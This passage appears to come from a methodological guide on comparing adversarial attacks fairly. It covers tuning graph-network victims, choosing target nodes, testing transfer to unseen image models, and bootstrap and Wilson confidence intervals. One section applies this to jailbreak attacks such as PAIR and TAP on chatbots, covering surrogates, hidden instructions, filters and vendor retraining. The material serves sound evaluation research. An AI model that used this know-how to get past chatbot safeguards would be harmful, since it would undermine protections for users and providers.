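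Tuning the victims can change how attacks compare, because it affects some attacks' success rates more than others. Against GIN and another victim, GraphSAGE, tuning lowered the naive baseline's success rate by 9.2 points on average and moved it down the ranking by 2.7 places. Tests on untuned victims would have greatly overstated the baseline's performance relative to the other attacks.

A fixed victim is reasonable when many people download a model and use it with its default settings, because an attacker will meet exactly that model. Otherwise, the team should tune the victim as a developer would, for accuracy on clean validation data. It should finish tuning before anyone sees an attack result, because several settings may give almost the same accuracy, and someone who had seen the results could choose the one that favours A.

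A team will usually have to try far fewer than 2,187 combinations. With ten splits and 30 combinations, it trains 300 models to tune one type of victim, which takes little time on a small citation network. For the comparison, it matters most that A and B then attack the same trained victims. The benchmark's procedure runs one attack at a time, so its victims and targets match across attacks only if the program reuses the same seeds. Saving the trained victims and the list of targets is safer than relying on seeds.

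### A baseline that takes one second

The naive baseline, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate. It picks edges partly at random, with a preference for well-connected nodes. On Cora, it took 0.9 seconds in total to make five changes for each of the 50 targets, compared with 63 seconds for Nettack. On PubMed, the times were 1.6 seconds and 29 minutes.

Against undefended victims on citation networks, the baseline was usually the weakest attack. But against defended victims, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings (three networks, three victims and five budgets) and in 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

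The baseline's success varied greatly between defences. It beat every other attack in 26 of 30 settings against a defence called GRAND, but always came last against GCN-Jaccard. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences designed to stop carefully optimised attacks may miss simpler changes. A new attack that beats the baseline on an undefended victim may still lose to it on a defended one, so the team should run the baseline on every victim.

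The baseline isn't a purely random attack. It beat random edge changes in 84% of the settings tested, by an average of 5.2 points. Including both the baseline and random edge changes in the comparison would show how much of A's success comes from changing the graph at all and how much comes from choosing the changes well.

Low success rates for every attack can also mean that something is wrong with the test. On Chameleon, the defence GNNGuard removed every edge in the graph, so changing edges could not fool the victim, and all seven attacks scored exactly zero at every budget. The team should look into any result of exactly zero and report each victim's accuracy without an attack, which would show whether removing the edges had made the victim useless.

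### Choosing the target items

The usual way of choosing targets on a graph relies on the classification margin, the victim's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y-\max_{c\neq y} g(v)_c$$

Here g(v) is the victim's list of scores for node v, and y is the correct class. If the victim gives a paper's true topic a score of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, the margin is 0.50. Since the paper that introduced Nettack, researchers have commonly targeted the 10 correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random.

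Ngo and colleagues instead use five groups of 10 nodes: the most connected, the least connected, those with the largest margins, those with the smallest, and a random group. Against undefended victims on the citation networks, the attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the most connected nodes. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks misled the victims on an average of 88% of papers with one link, 61% with five and 31% with ten. The decline isn't steady, as the rate was 47% for papers with twelve links, with a very large spread.

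Part of the reason well-connected nodes are hard to attack may be that a fixed budget of false links makes up a smaller share of their links. One false link is half the links of a paper that previously had one, but only a twenty-first of the links of a paper that had twenty. In the original Nettack experiments, the budget grew with the number of links, which would probably narrow the difference. The finding that well-connected nodes are hard to attack applies to budgets of one to five edges.

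Adding a group of very well-connected targets lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average. For PR-BCD on PubMed, with GCN as the victim and three changed edges, the drop was about 26 points. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated how well attacks work. Whether they did depends on what the success rate is meant to estimate. Very well-connected papers are rare in a citation network, but they make up at least a fifth of the benchmark's targets. Neither an average over the benchmark's five groups nor one over the older mix estimates the success rate on a typical paper.

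The weighting can decide which attack wins. Suppose that 90% of the papers in a network have few links and 10% have many:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on papers with few links | 60% | 52% |
| Success on papers with many links | 5% | 25% |
| Average with equal weights | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Average weighted by share of the network | 54.5% | 49.3% |

B would be better for an attacker interested in famous papers, and A for one interested in papers in general. A team that wants a single figure for the whole network should draw its targets at random, or weight each group by its share of the network. It can still add groups of special interest and report them separately. These groups need to be fairly large. Ten nodes in each of 15 training runs give 150 outcomes, and at a success rate of 40% the standard error is at least 4 percentage points.

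Target images vary just as much in how easy they are to attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested Witches' Brew on 100 pictures of planes, trying to get a ResNet-18 to label each picture as each of nine other classes. They trained the victim eight times for every combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 78.9%, but the attack succeeded every time on 59% of combinations and less than 40% of the time on 17%.

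In the 2021 benchmark, the same attack succeeded only 45% of the time on a ResNet-18, also with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. That study drew its targets from all ten classes and trained the victim for 200 passes through the data, compared with 40 in the newer study, so neither study's success rate describes the attack in general.

Xu and colleagues can partly predict which images will be hard to attack. They train clean models from 100 random starting points and record how often each image is classified correctly throughout training. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 most consistently recognised images and 93.8% on the 50 least consistent. But the measure is better at separating these extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 random images from one class, its correlation with the success of Witches' Brew was only −0.14, and the measure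 didn't work consistently on TinyImageNet.

They recommend that researchers report success on the hardest images, because an average can hide an attack's failures. This makes sense if the attacker needs one particular image misread. But an attacker who can choose among many images will pick easy ones, so results on the hardest images would lead a defender to underestimate the risk from that attacker. Hard images still leave more room for A and B to differ, as do defended victims and smaller budgets. However, the team must identify the hard images from clean models, not from the results of A or B.

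### Which items to count

The team also has to decide how to handle target items that a victim gets wrong before any attack. It can count all the items, only those that this victim gets right, or only those that every victim in the study gets right.

| Before the attack | Papers | V wrong after A | V wrong after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and W both right | 60 | 24 | 27 |
| V right, W wrong | 20 | 16 | 9 |
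| V wrong | 20 | 14 | 20 |

The same outcomes give three different comparisons:

| Papers counted | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 54% | 56% |
| The 80 that V gets right | 50% | 45% |
| The 60 that both victims get right | 40% | 45% |

A is ahead only in the middle row. It does worse when all papers count because it accidentally corrected six of V's mistakes, which can happen when an attack removes a misleading link. A also does especially well on papers that W gets wrong, and the last row excludes these.

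Counting all the items measures how often the model will be wrong while under attack. By this count, an attack that does nothing scores 20% against V. To compare two attacks on one victim, it is usually best to count only the items that V gets right.

Attacking only the papers a victim classifies correctly works less well for comparing victims. A poor classifier may get only the 60 easiest papers right, while a good one gets 90 right, including many borderline papers that are easy to flip. The good classifier could then look more vulnerable just because its test included harder papers. Ngo and colleagues choose targets separately for each trained victim, so differences between their victims may partly reflect different targets.

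Using only the items that all victims get right solves this problem, but it favours easy items, and each added victim shrinks the set. If five victims each got 80% of the papers right and their mistakes were independent, only 33 of 100 papers would remain. Real victims tend to make the same mistakes, so the loss would usually be smaller. Adding a very weak victim could still remove most of the borderline papers on which A and B differ.

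When an attack aims for a particular wrong answer, the team also has to find and exclude items on which the victim already gives that answer. In one analysis, Xu and colleagues dropped 1,135 of 9,000 image-class pairs for this reason, where the class is the wrong answer the attack aims for. Counting the dropped pairs as successes would raise a 75% success rate on the remaining pairs to 78% overall. They had to drop an unusually large share because clean models often misread half of their images.

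The dated file for A and B already limits the count to papers that the victim gets right without an attack. If the team also publishes the outcomes for the excluded papers, readers can calculate the rate with a different denominator.

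## Testing on victim models the attacker has not seen

An attack can succeed almost every time on the model it was built on, called the surrogate, but rarely on other models. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, each of two attacks fooled its surrogate on more than 99% of images, but their average success rates on other detectors were 7.2% and 19.5%.

To learn how well A and B would work for an attacker without access to the victim, the team has to test them on unseen victims, which are models that played no part in building, tuning or selecting either attack. Unseen victims can still differ in how closely they resemble the surrogates, and which attack wins can depend on that resemblance.

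### Degrees of "unseen"

A victim can differ from a surrogate in at least four ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the weights | The same architecture, trained again on the same data with another seed |
| The architecture, within a known family | A larger or later version of a network the attacker has |
| The family | A transformer, when the attacker has only convolutional networks |
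| The training data | The same architecture, trained on photographs from another source |

Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers split the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The first three rows run roughly from easy to hard for the attacker. In any of them, the victim may also have been trained on new data, which is why the DUMB cases vary data and architecture separately.

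The deepfake study measured how much each kind of resemblance helps. It trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. Each detector served as a surrogate against the other 59, giving 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs for each attack.

Two detectors with the same architecture may also share their pretraining, so simple averages over these pairs would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared pairs that matched on the other recorded features. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate, with 95% intervals. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks, and CW-EOT looks for changes that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted or blurred with noise.

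| Surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Family only | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

AutoAttack depends mostly on a matching architecture, and CW-EOT on matching pretraining and data. A test that changes only the architecture would therefore weaken AutoAttack more than CW-EOT, and changing only the data would have the opposite effect.

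The study trained each detector once, so no two detectors differ only in their weights, and we can't tell how much the results would change with new seeds. Many of the detectors were also mediocre. They averaged 75.3 on the full mixture of fakes, where guessing would score 50.

In a second analysis in the same study, the ranking itself changes. This analysis counts an image as a success if the version built on at least one permitted surrogate fools the victim.

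| Permitted surrogates | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Every other detector | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Only those with another architecture and without the victim's full set of training fakes | 29.7% | 62.6% |

AutoAttack is slightly ahead when every surrogate is permitted but trails by 33 points under the stricter rule. These percentages are a poor guide to how often a single attempt succeeds, since the first row allows 59 tries per image and the second 30 or 40. An attacker would also need a way to tell which try had worked. Even the stricter rule lets half of the surrogates share the victim's pretraining, the kind of similarity that helps CW-EOT most. Excluding those surrogates too might well have produced a smaller gap.

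Adversarial training is a fifth way a victim can differ from the models the attacker has seen. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) built attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates and tested them on both kinds of victim. Adversarially trained victims classified 48.1% of images correctly when the attack was built on ordinary surrogates, but 13.2% when it was built on adversarially trained ones. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tested 13 attacks against eight defences, also reports that an attack's success can depend heavily on whether the surrogate and victim are similarly robust.

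Attacks from the two kinds of surrogate differed less in strength against ordinary victims, which kept 32.9% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 26.6% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. Fenaux and colleagues, in contrast, found that undefended surrogates did far better than defended ones against undefended victims. Awad and colleagues tested one attack and four surrogate architectures in this comparison, so their result may not hold for others. In both studies, defended surrogates worked better against defended victims.

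### Three groups of models

To test A and B on unseen victims, the team divides its models into surrogates, development victims and test victims. It computes the attacks on the surrogates. It uses the development victims to choose settings, including which surrogate to use, and keeps the test victims for the final run.

The attacker can own the development victims as well as the surrogate, so using them doesn't break any rule about what the attacker knows. They are necessary because success on the surrogate predicts transfer poorly.

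The team runs the finished attacks on the test victims once. If it looks at the results and then improves A, those models have become development victims, and the team needs new test victims for the final comparison. The same applies if it drops a test victim because the results look odd, unless it reports the comparison both with and without that victim.

One choice of test victims might happen to suit A, so it is better to rotate whole families through the test role. With twelve models in four families of three, the rotation could look like this:

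| Round | Surrogates | Development victims | Test victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Families 1 and 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 |
| 2 | Families 2 and 3 | Family 4 | Family 1 |
| 3 | Families 3 and 4 | Family 1 | Family 2 |
| 4 | Families 4 and 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |

Each round tests six surrogates on three victims, so the four rounds produce 72 surrogate-victim pairs for each attack. Family 4 is the test family in round 1 and supplies surrogates in round 3. This reuse is harmless if a program repeats the tuning from scratch in every round. Rotating single models instead of whole families would be a weaker test, because a model closely related to each victim would usually remain among the surrogates.

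Rotating the test family doesn't remove the influence of what an attack's inventor already knew. Someone who spent a year improving A on a popular set of public networks has in effect used them all for development, even if the final program never uses the test family. The only remedy is to include some victim models that were released after the attack was finished.

A test can be labelled "black-box" even when the attack was built using the victim model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a medical-imaging study, tested seven attacks on four convolutional networks and three transformers. It called a test "black-box" when the surrogate and victim were different models, and it tested transfer only within each family. One attack combined all the surrogates in a family. Every model in the family also served as a victim, so the combination, as described, included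 the victim. This attack scored 92.3% in the "black-box" tests, while the other six scored between 80.5% and 81.4%.

Another problem with those figures is that Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs, without training them further on the medical images. Such a network has never learned to tell one skin lesion from another, so it would probably get most of the images wrong even without an attack. Measuring each victim's accuracy on unaltered images would have revealed this.

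### TA-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, applied a similar division on a large scale. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks on ImageNet classifiers. It uses ten development models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and one MLP-Mixer. Each is used in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. Another 15 models are used only as victims.

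The researchers chose each attack's settings using 500 images and the ten development models, then tested on 5,000 other images. Every attack took 100 steps and could change a pixel by at most 8/255. The results are the victims' accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

Each victim kept its own preprocessing, which the attacker didn't know. A ResNet-50, for example, resized the image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224. Many earlier studies had skipped this preprocessing. For a basic attack built on ResNet-50, restoring it raised the victims' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%. The attack's success rate therefore fell from about 14% to about 12%, a loss of about an eighth of its successes.

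Three attacks, VT, IR and TAIG, compute many gradients at every step (20 for VT), each on a slightly altered copy of the image, and average them. Comparing them with an attack that computes one gradient per step would give them an advantage from the extra computation. Li and colleagues therefore built a simple baseline for each attack, with the same kinds of alteration and the same number of gradients, but without the idea proposed in the original paper. Each baseline beat the corresponding attack. Most of the benefit of these attacks may therefore have come from the averaging.

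The ranking of other attacks depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the image. Many papers test a new idea with a basic optimiser called I-FGSM. Li and colleagues searched combinations of known improvements, found a much stronger optimiser, and tested the same ideas with it. The table gives the victims' accuracy, averaged over all ten surrogates.

| Attack | With the basic optimiser | With the stronger one |
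|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |

With the basic optimiser, NAA had the best average of the attacks that worked on all ten surrogates. With the stronger optimiser, NAA did no better than the optimiser alone, and FIA did worse. An attacker would use the best optimiser available, so NAA's 19-point gain in the first column has little practical value. When comparing A and B, the team should therefore give both attacks any general improvement that works with either.

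The ranking of the attacks also depended on the surrogate. With the basic optimiser, FIA beat NAA when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19, two older convolutional networks, and lost on the other eight surrogates. A study that used only those two would have ranked the attacks wrongly for the other eight.

The figures for the best attack differ between the main text and the appendix, because they come from different victims:

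| Attack and surrogate | Development victims | 15 further victims |
|---|---|---|
| SE on DeiT-B | 18.6% | 36.4% |
| LinBP on ConvNeXt-B | 18.8% | 30.8% |
| Optimiser alone on DeiT-B | 36.6% | 48.9% |
| Optimiser alone on ConvNeXt-B | 33.6% | 42.5% |

SE led by 0.2 points on the development victims, but on the new ones it trailed LinBP by 5.6 points and fell to fifth. Victim accuracy under SE rose by nearly 18 points. Choosing SE's settings on the development victims could explain some of that rise. But accuracy under the optimiser alone rose by 12 points on the same surrogate, so most of the change probably reflects victims that are harder to fool. LinBP's 30.8% is the figure to quote from TA-Bench for the best attack on unseen models.

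The 15 further victims are unseen only in a limited sense. At least six, including ViT-L and Swin V2-L, are larger or later versions of development models, so they belong in the second row of this section's first table. The benchmark also assumes that the attacker knows the victims' training data, and it doesn't test attacks without that knowledge.

An attack's results on ordinary victims also don't predict its results on defended ones. MoreBayesian and RFA both prepare a special surrogate, and RFA does so with adversarial training. With the stronger optimiser, MoreBayesian lowered the development victims' accuracy to 27.1%, and RFA lowered it to 43.0%. On three adversarially trained victims, RFA was more effective, lowering accuracy to 86.4% compared with 93.0% for MoreBayesian.

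### Reporting every pair

A benchmark of this kind should publish results for every pair of surrogate and victim, because an average can hide a reversal. The next table shows the victims' accuracy under SGM, an attack in TA-Bench, when Li and colleagues used a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B) as surrogates.

| Victim | Built on ResNet-50 | Built on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
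| VGG-19 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Inception v3 | 7.9% | 36.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.4% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| DeiT-B | 47.6% | 28.8% |
| BEiT-B | 36.8% | 15.6% |
| Swin-B | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.7% | 25.9% |
| Mean of the eight | 29.9% | 28.6% |

ResNet-50 is the better surrogate against the four convolutional victims, and ViT-B is better against the other four. Their means over all eight victims are almost equal. Averages are comparable only when they cover the same victims, and those reported by Li and colleagues do not. They report a wider gap, 32.0% against 28.8%, because the first average also includes ViT-B as a victim and the second includes ResNet-50.

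DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B and Swin-B has a different one, yet DeiT-B resisted the attack developed on ViT-B better than Swin-B did. How a network was trained can evidently matter as much as its architecture, so a victim with a familiar architecture may still be hard to attack.

The team should also report the victim on which each attack does worst. In the table, that is Swin-B for ResNet-50 (47.7%) and EfficientNetV2-M for ViT-B (37.2%), so ViT-B is the safer surrogate for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. TA-Bench also reports a "worst" figure, but it is for the worst surrogate, averaged over victims.

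In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common settings, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on seven other ordinary networks and five defences. In one test, which required the attack to produce a particular wrong label, an attack called L2T averaged a 53.0% success rate over the 12 victims, and one called OPS averaged 33.8%. But L2T failed completely on one defence and scored below 3% on three others, while OPS scored at least 13% on every victim. L2T therefore suits an attacker who expects an undefended victim, but OPS is the better choice if the attacker can't rule out a defence.

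Those two averages leave out the surrogate. Wang and colleagues' printed averages include it, which makes every attack look better at transfer than it is. MI-FGSM, a standard attack from 2018, averages 38.3% with ResNet-50 included and 33.1% without it. The size of the error varies between attacks. The one-step attack FGSM leads the basic I-FGSM by 2.6 points in the printed averages and by 7.0 points on the other 12 models, because I-FGSM's best result by far is on the surrogate.

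Including the surrogate in the average can reverse a ranking. The printed average is 48.1% for IAA and 47.0% for MTA, but it includes ResNet-50, the model IAA was built on. MTA trains its own surrogate, so ResNet-50 is another victim for it. Without the ResNet-50 column, MTA leads by 45.2% to 43.7%.

The review also warns about unfair comparisons and points out that several newer attacks, including AI-FGTM, fail to beat the older VMI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM is the gradient-averaging method that TA-Bench calls VT, and the review matched the number of steps, not the number of gradients. Much of VMI-FGSM's lead over AI-FGTM (52.7% to 36.3% in the printed averages) may therefore come from computing about 20 times as many gradients. A fairer comparison is with MI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per step, as AI-FGTM does. AI-FGTM also loses to MI-FGSM, by two points, so the criticism holds in a milder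 form.

Some of the reported successes against defences may be images that the victim would have misclassified without an attack, because the review's formula counts every wrong answer. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM differ greatly on ordinary networks, but against the adversarially trained victim they scored 39.7%, 40.6% and 41.9%. A large part of these rates probably comes from such images.

### Several surrogates at once

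An attacker who doesn't know the victim's family can build one attack on several surrogates at once. More elaborate versions weight the surrogates unequally, and some query the victim a few times to adjust the weights. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It argues that earlier tests were biased because the surrogates suited the victims, the victims had no defences, and nobody checked whether the queries helped.

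Brau and colleagues point out that the original papers used anywhere from 3 to 20 surrogates, so their success rates weren't comparable. The benchmark gives every attack the same surrogates in each setting. Some settings use surrogates from the victim's family, while others use surrogates from different families or a victim with a defence.

The attacks transferred well when the surrogates came from the victim's model family, but succeeded much less often when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the reported gains came from this similarity and few from the design of the attacks. Using queries to adjust the surrogates' weights never beat a plain average of the surrogates. Attackers did better when they used the queries only to check whether an attempt had worked, and tried again if it hadn't.

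The figures in the 2026 review support the finding about simple averaging, although Wang and colleagues write there that four methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform it. They report averages of 66.8% for simple averaging and 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7% for the four methods, so only one does better, by 0.3 points on 1,000 images. These averages include the four surrogates. On the nine actual victim models, simple averaging scores 52.2% and the best of the four methods scores 52.6%.

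If A uses several surrogates and B only one, the team should therefore also run B on a plain average of A's surrogates.

### Language models and closed victims

Many attacks on chatbots, including PAIR and TAP, revise a request after reading the victim's replies, so the victim is not unseen. Running them afresh on five chatbots measures how well they adapt to each one. To measure transfer, the team has to build the requests on surrogate chatbots, choose the settings on development chatbots, save the wordings, and send them unchanged to the test victims. If the limit is ten tries, the team saves ten wordings per request and fixes their order in advance.

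Chatbots also have something like preprocessing, since companies often put hidden instructions before the user's request and filter both requests and replies. If the claim is about a public service, the team should leave all of this in place. For a claim about the model itself, the team should use open weights or the plainest interface the company offers, and report which it used.

With a closed model, the team can't tell how much the victim has in common with models the attacker has already seen. The company may not disclose the architecture or the training data. Products with different names may also run on the same underlying model, so testing three products could mean testing only one victim.

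Updates to the victim can also put older attacks at a disadvantage, because a company may train its model to refuse the wordings in published papers. If attack B came out two years ago and A is new, B may do badly because the victim has been trained against it. The team can reduce this handicap by running B's procedure again to produce fresh wordings, but a victim that has learned to recognise B's whole approach will still resist them. The result would then be true of the victim as it is today, but would give little evidence of how A will do once it has been public for as long as B.

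The team can check for updates to the victim by sending the same small set of requests at the start, middle and end of the experiment. If the replies change clearly, the victim has probably changed. Sending the test requests also reveals them to the company, which may train on them, so they may be of little use in a later study of the same service.

Some chatbots are also trained on the output of others. Vicuna's developers, for instance, trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. An attack built on Vicuna and tested on ChatGPT therefore uses a surrogate trained on the victim's output, even if the attacker never queried ChatGPT. Many other models are fine-tuned from the same few public ones. In the deepfake study, shared pretraining added 9 to 21 points to the success rate even though each detector had trained further on its own task, which suggests that a common origin can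 matter a great deal. Those detectors were small image models, and the effect in language models could be larger or smaller.

The team can use its own logs to prove that no reply from a test victim influenced either attack. It is still assuming that the victims and surrogates are unrelated, which the logs can't confirm, so the write-up should list each victim's developer and any known ancestry.

Testing on two open models can help the team interpret results on the closed ones. One should be a known relative of the surrogate, such as a version that another group trained further, and the other should have a documented training history with no connection to the surrogate. If A beats B on both, a hidden relationship between the surrogate and the closed victims is less likely to explain A's lead on them. If A wins only on the relative, its lead on a closed model may be due to that model being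 related to the surrogate, and the team has no evidence that the lead would carry over to an unrelated victim.

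## Computing bootstrap confidence intervals

Attack A succeeded in 45% of its 500 tries and attack B in 41%, but with other splits, victims or target items this four-point gap might have been one point or seven. The bootstrap can produce a confidence interval for the gap, or for almost any other quantity, by repeatedly resampling the results. However, it works poorly when there are only a few independent results to resample, and the team has only five data splits.

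Here are the same tries divided by split, with 100 target items in each:

| Split | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Attack A's success rate varies by 14 points across splits, and attack B's by 12. The paired difference varies by only 4 points, because both attacks do better on the splits that make the victim easier to fool.

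### Resampling the splits

To bootstrap the mean difference, the team takes four steps:

1. Draw five rows from the table at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some rows may come up twice and others not at all.
2. Average the five differences. Drawing splits 3, 5, 5, 1 and 2, for example, gives 0.048.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the averages.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

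The remaining range is the 95% percentile interval. With five rows there are only 3,125 possible draws, all equally likely, so the team can list them instead of sampling. The interval runs from 0.028 to 0.052.

Drawing whole rows keeps the success rates of A and B on the same split paired. If the team drew the two attacks' rates separately, differences in difficulty between splits would no longer cancel out, and the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.10.

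A percentile interval can sit too high or too low when the data are lopsided. The BCa interval (short for "bias-corrected and accelerated") uses the same resampled averages but cuts them off at different percentiles. It finds each cut-off with the formula

$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a\,(z_0+z)}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction, z₀, depends on how many resampled averages fall below the observed one, and is zero if exactly half do. The acceleration, a, reflects skewness, and the team estimates it by recalculating the result with each observation left out in turn.

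If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula gives the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If 54% of the resampled averages fell below the observed one and a were zero, z₀ would be 0.10, and BCa would use the 3.9th and 98.5th percentiles instead. The five differences in the table are symmetric around 0.04, so neither correction has any effect and BCa also gives an interval of 0.028 to 0.052.

### Why five splits are too few

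The classical alternative is the t interval,

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where d̄ is the mean difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and K the number of splits. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and depends on K. For the five differences, s is 0.0158 and t is 2.776, so the interval runs from 0.020 to 0.060. It is nearly two-thirds wider than the bootstrap interval.

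The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. It treats the five observed differences as the whole population, which makes the spread of the resampled averages about 11% too small. It also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from only five results. The t interval accounts for that uncertainty by extending 2.776 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

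If the differences follow a bell curve, an interval as narrow as 0.028 to 0.052 will contain the true mean only about 84% of the time. Taking a million resamples instead of a thousand doesn't help, because they all come from the same five numbers. Using more splits does help, because it brings the bootstrap interval closer to the t interval. The bootstrap interval is typically about 18% narrower with ten splits, 9% with 20 and 4% with 50.

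André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found the same pattern in more realistic data. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results, using 19 models on each of 12 tasks that involve outlining organs or tumours. They then drew 10,000 small samples from each distribution and counted how often the intervals contained the true average. This share, called coverage, should be 95%. With ten images per sample, coverage for a standard measure of overlap was 92.5% for the t interval and 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. With 50 images, BCa was as reliable as the t interval, and the percentile method was slightly less reliable.

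Dalitz (2018), in *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, also found lower coverage for the bootstrap than for the classical interval, and recommends the bootstrap only where other methods can't be applied. That advice is sound for five splits but a little too strict for samples of 50 or more, where André and colleagues found little difference.

The t interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which five results can't confirm. Neither method can account for rare training failures that don't appear in those results.

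A few results can also lie close together by luck. Suppose that A alone succeeded on 40 of the 500 items and B alone on 20, which would produce the four-point gap. The attacks then disagree on 12% of the items. The choice of 100 targets per split would by itself make the difference vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.04^2}{100}}$$

or 3.4 points. The standard deviation in the table is only 1.6 points. An interval that ignores the splits and treats the 500 items as independent would run from 0.010 to 0.070. Such an interval leaves out a source of variation, so it should normally be the narrower of the two. When it turns out wider, the split results have probably understated the uncertainty, and the team should report the wider interval.

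### When an attack never succeeds

If an attack fails on all 50 requests in a test, every bootstrap resample also consists of 50 failures, so the percentile interval runs from 0% to 0%. BCa doesn't work either, because leaving out any one request changes nothing and the formula for the acceleration a becomes zero divided by zero. The usual interval of two standard errors either way is also 0% to 0%. But an attack with a true success rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of failing 50 times in a row, so we can't conclude from this test that the attack never works.

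The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ would be within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

$$\frac{n\hat p+z^2/2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

where n is the number of tries and z is 1.96. With no successes in 50 tries, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/53.84, which is 7.1%. Dalitz also gives an exact upper limit for zero successes, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), and for 50 tries this is 7.1% as well.

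The choice of formula matters less when the success rate is far from 0% and 100%. For 225 successes in 500 tries, the Wilson interval is 40.7% to 49.4% and the usual interval is 40.6% to 49.4%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 items with true rates from 50% to 95%. With fewer than 50 items and a high true rate, the usual interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The percentile bootstrap's coverage was also erratic and rarely reached 95% when the true rate was 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed much closer to 95%. Swapping successes and failures leaves the calculation unchanged, so the results for a true rate of 95% also apply to an attack that succeeds 5% of the time.

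André and colleagues report similar figures for the accuracy of medical image classifiers, which, like an attack success rate, is a share of yes-or-no outcomes. With ten images, coverage was close to 95% for Wilson, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The differences were meaningful only below about 25 images. Even a reliable interval can be uninformative. With ten images, a typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide.

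For quantities that have no formula like Wilson's, Anglin suggests adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before bootstrapping. With no successes in 50 tries, this gives an interval of 0% to about 5.8%. In Anglin's simulations of simple proportions, these intervals consistently had coverage of 95% or more and were no wider than BCa's.

When a comparison of attacks reports a median, such as the median number of calls to the victim before the first success, the percentile bootstrap is a better choice than BCa. André and colleagues found that BCa's coverage for medians got worse as the sample grew. Leaving out one observation barely changes a median, so BCa has almost no information for estimating skewness.

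### What to resample

The Wilson interval and the simplest bootstrap both assume independent tries, but in the experiment with A and B, each group of 100 tries shares a split and a victim. The team therefore has to decide which parts of the experiment to resample, and this decision determines which sources of variation the interval reflects.

| The team resamples | The interval then allows for |
|---|---|
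| Target items | Other items from the same source |
| Training runs | The same victims trained with other seeds |
| Data splits | Other divisions of the same dataset |
| Victim architectures | Other architectures of the same kind |
| Runs of the attack | The attack's own random choices |

A bootstrap confidence interval doesn't generalize beyond anything the team holds fixed. If the team resamples only target items, the interval applies only to the particular trained victim models in the test, however many items there are.

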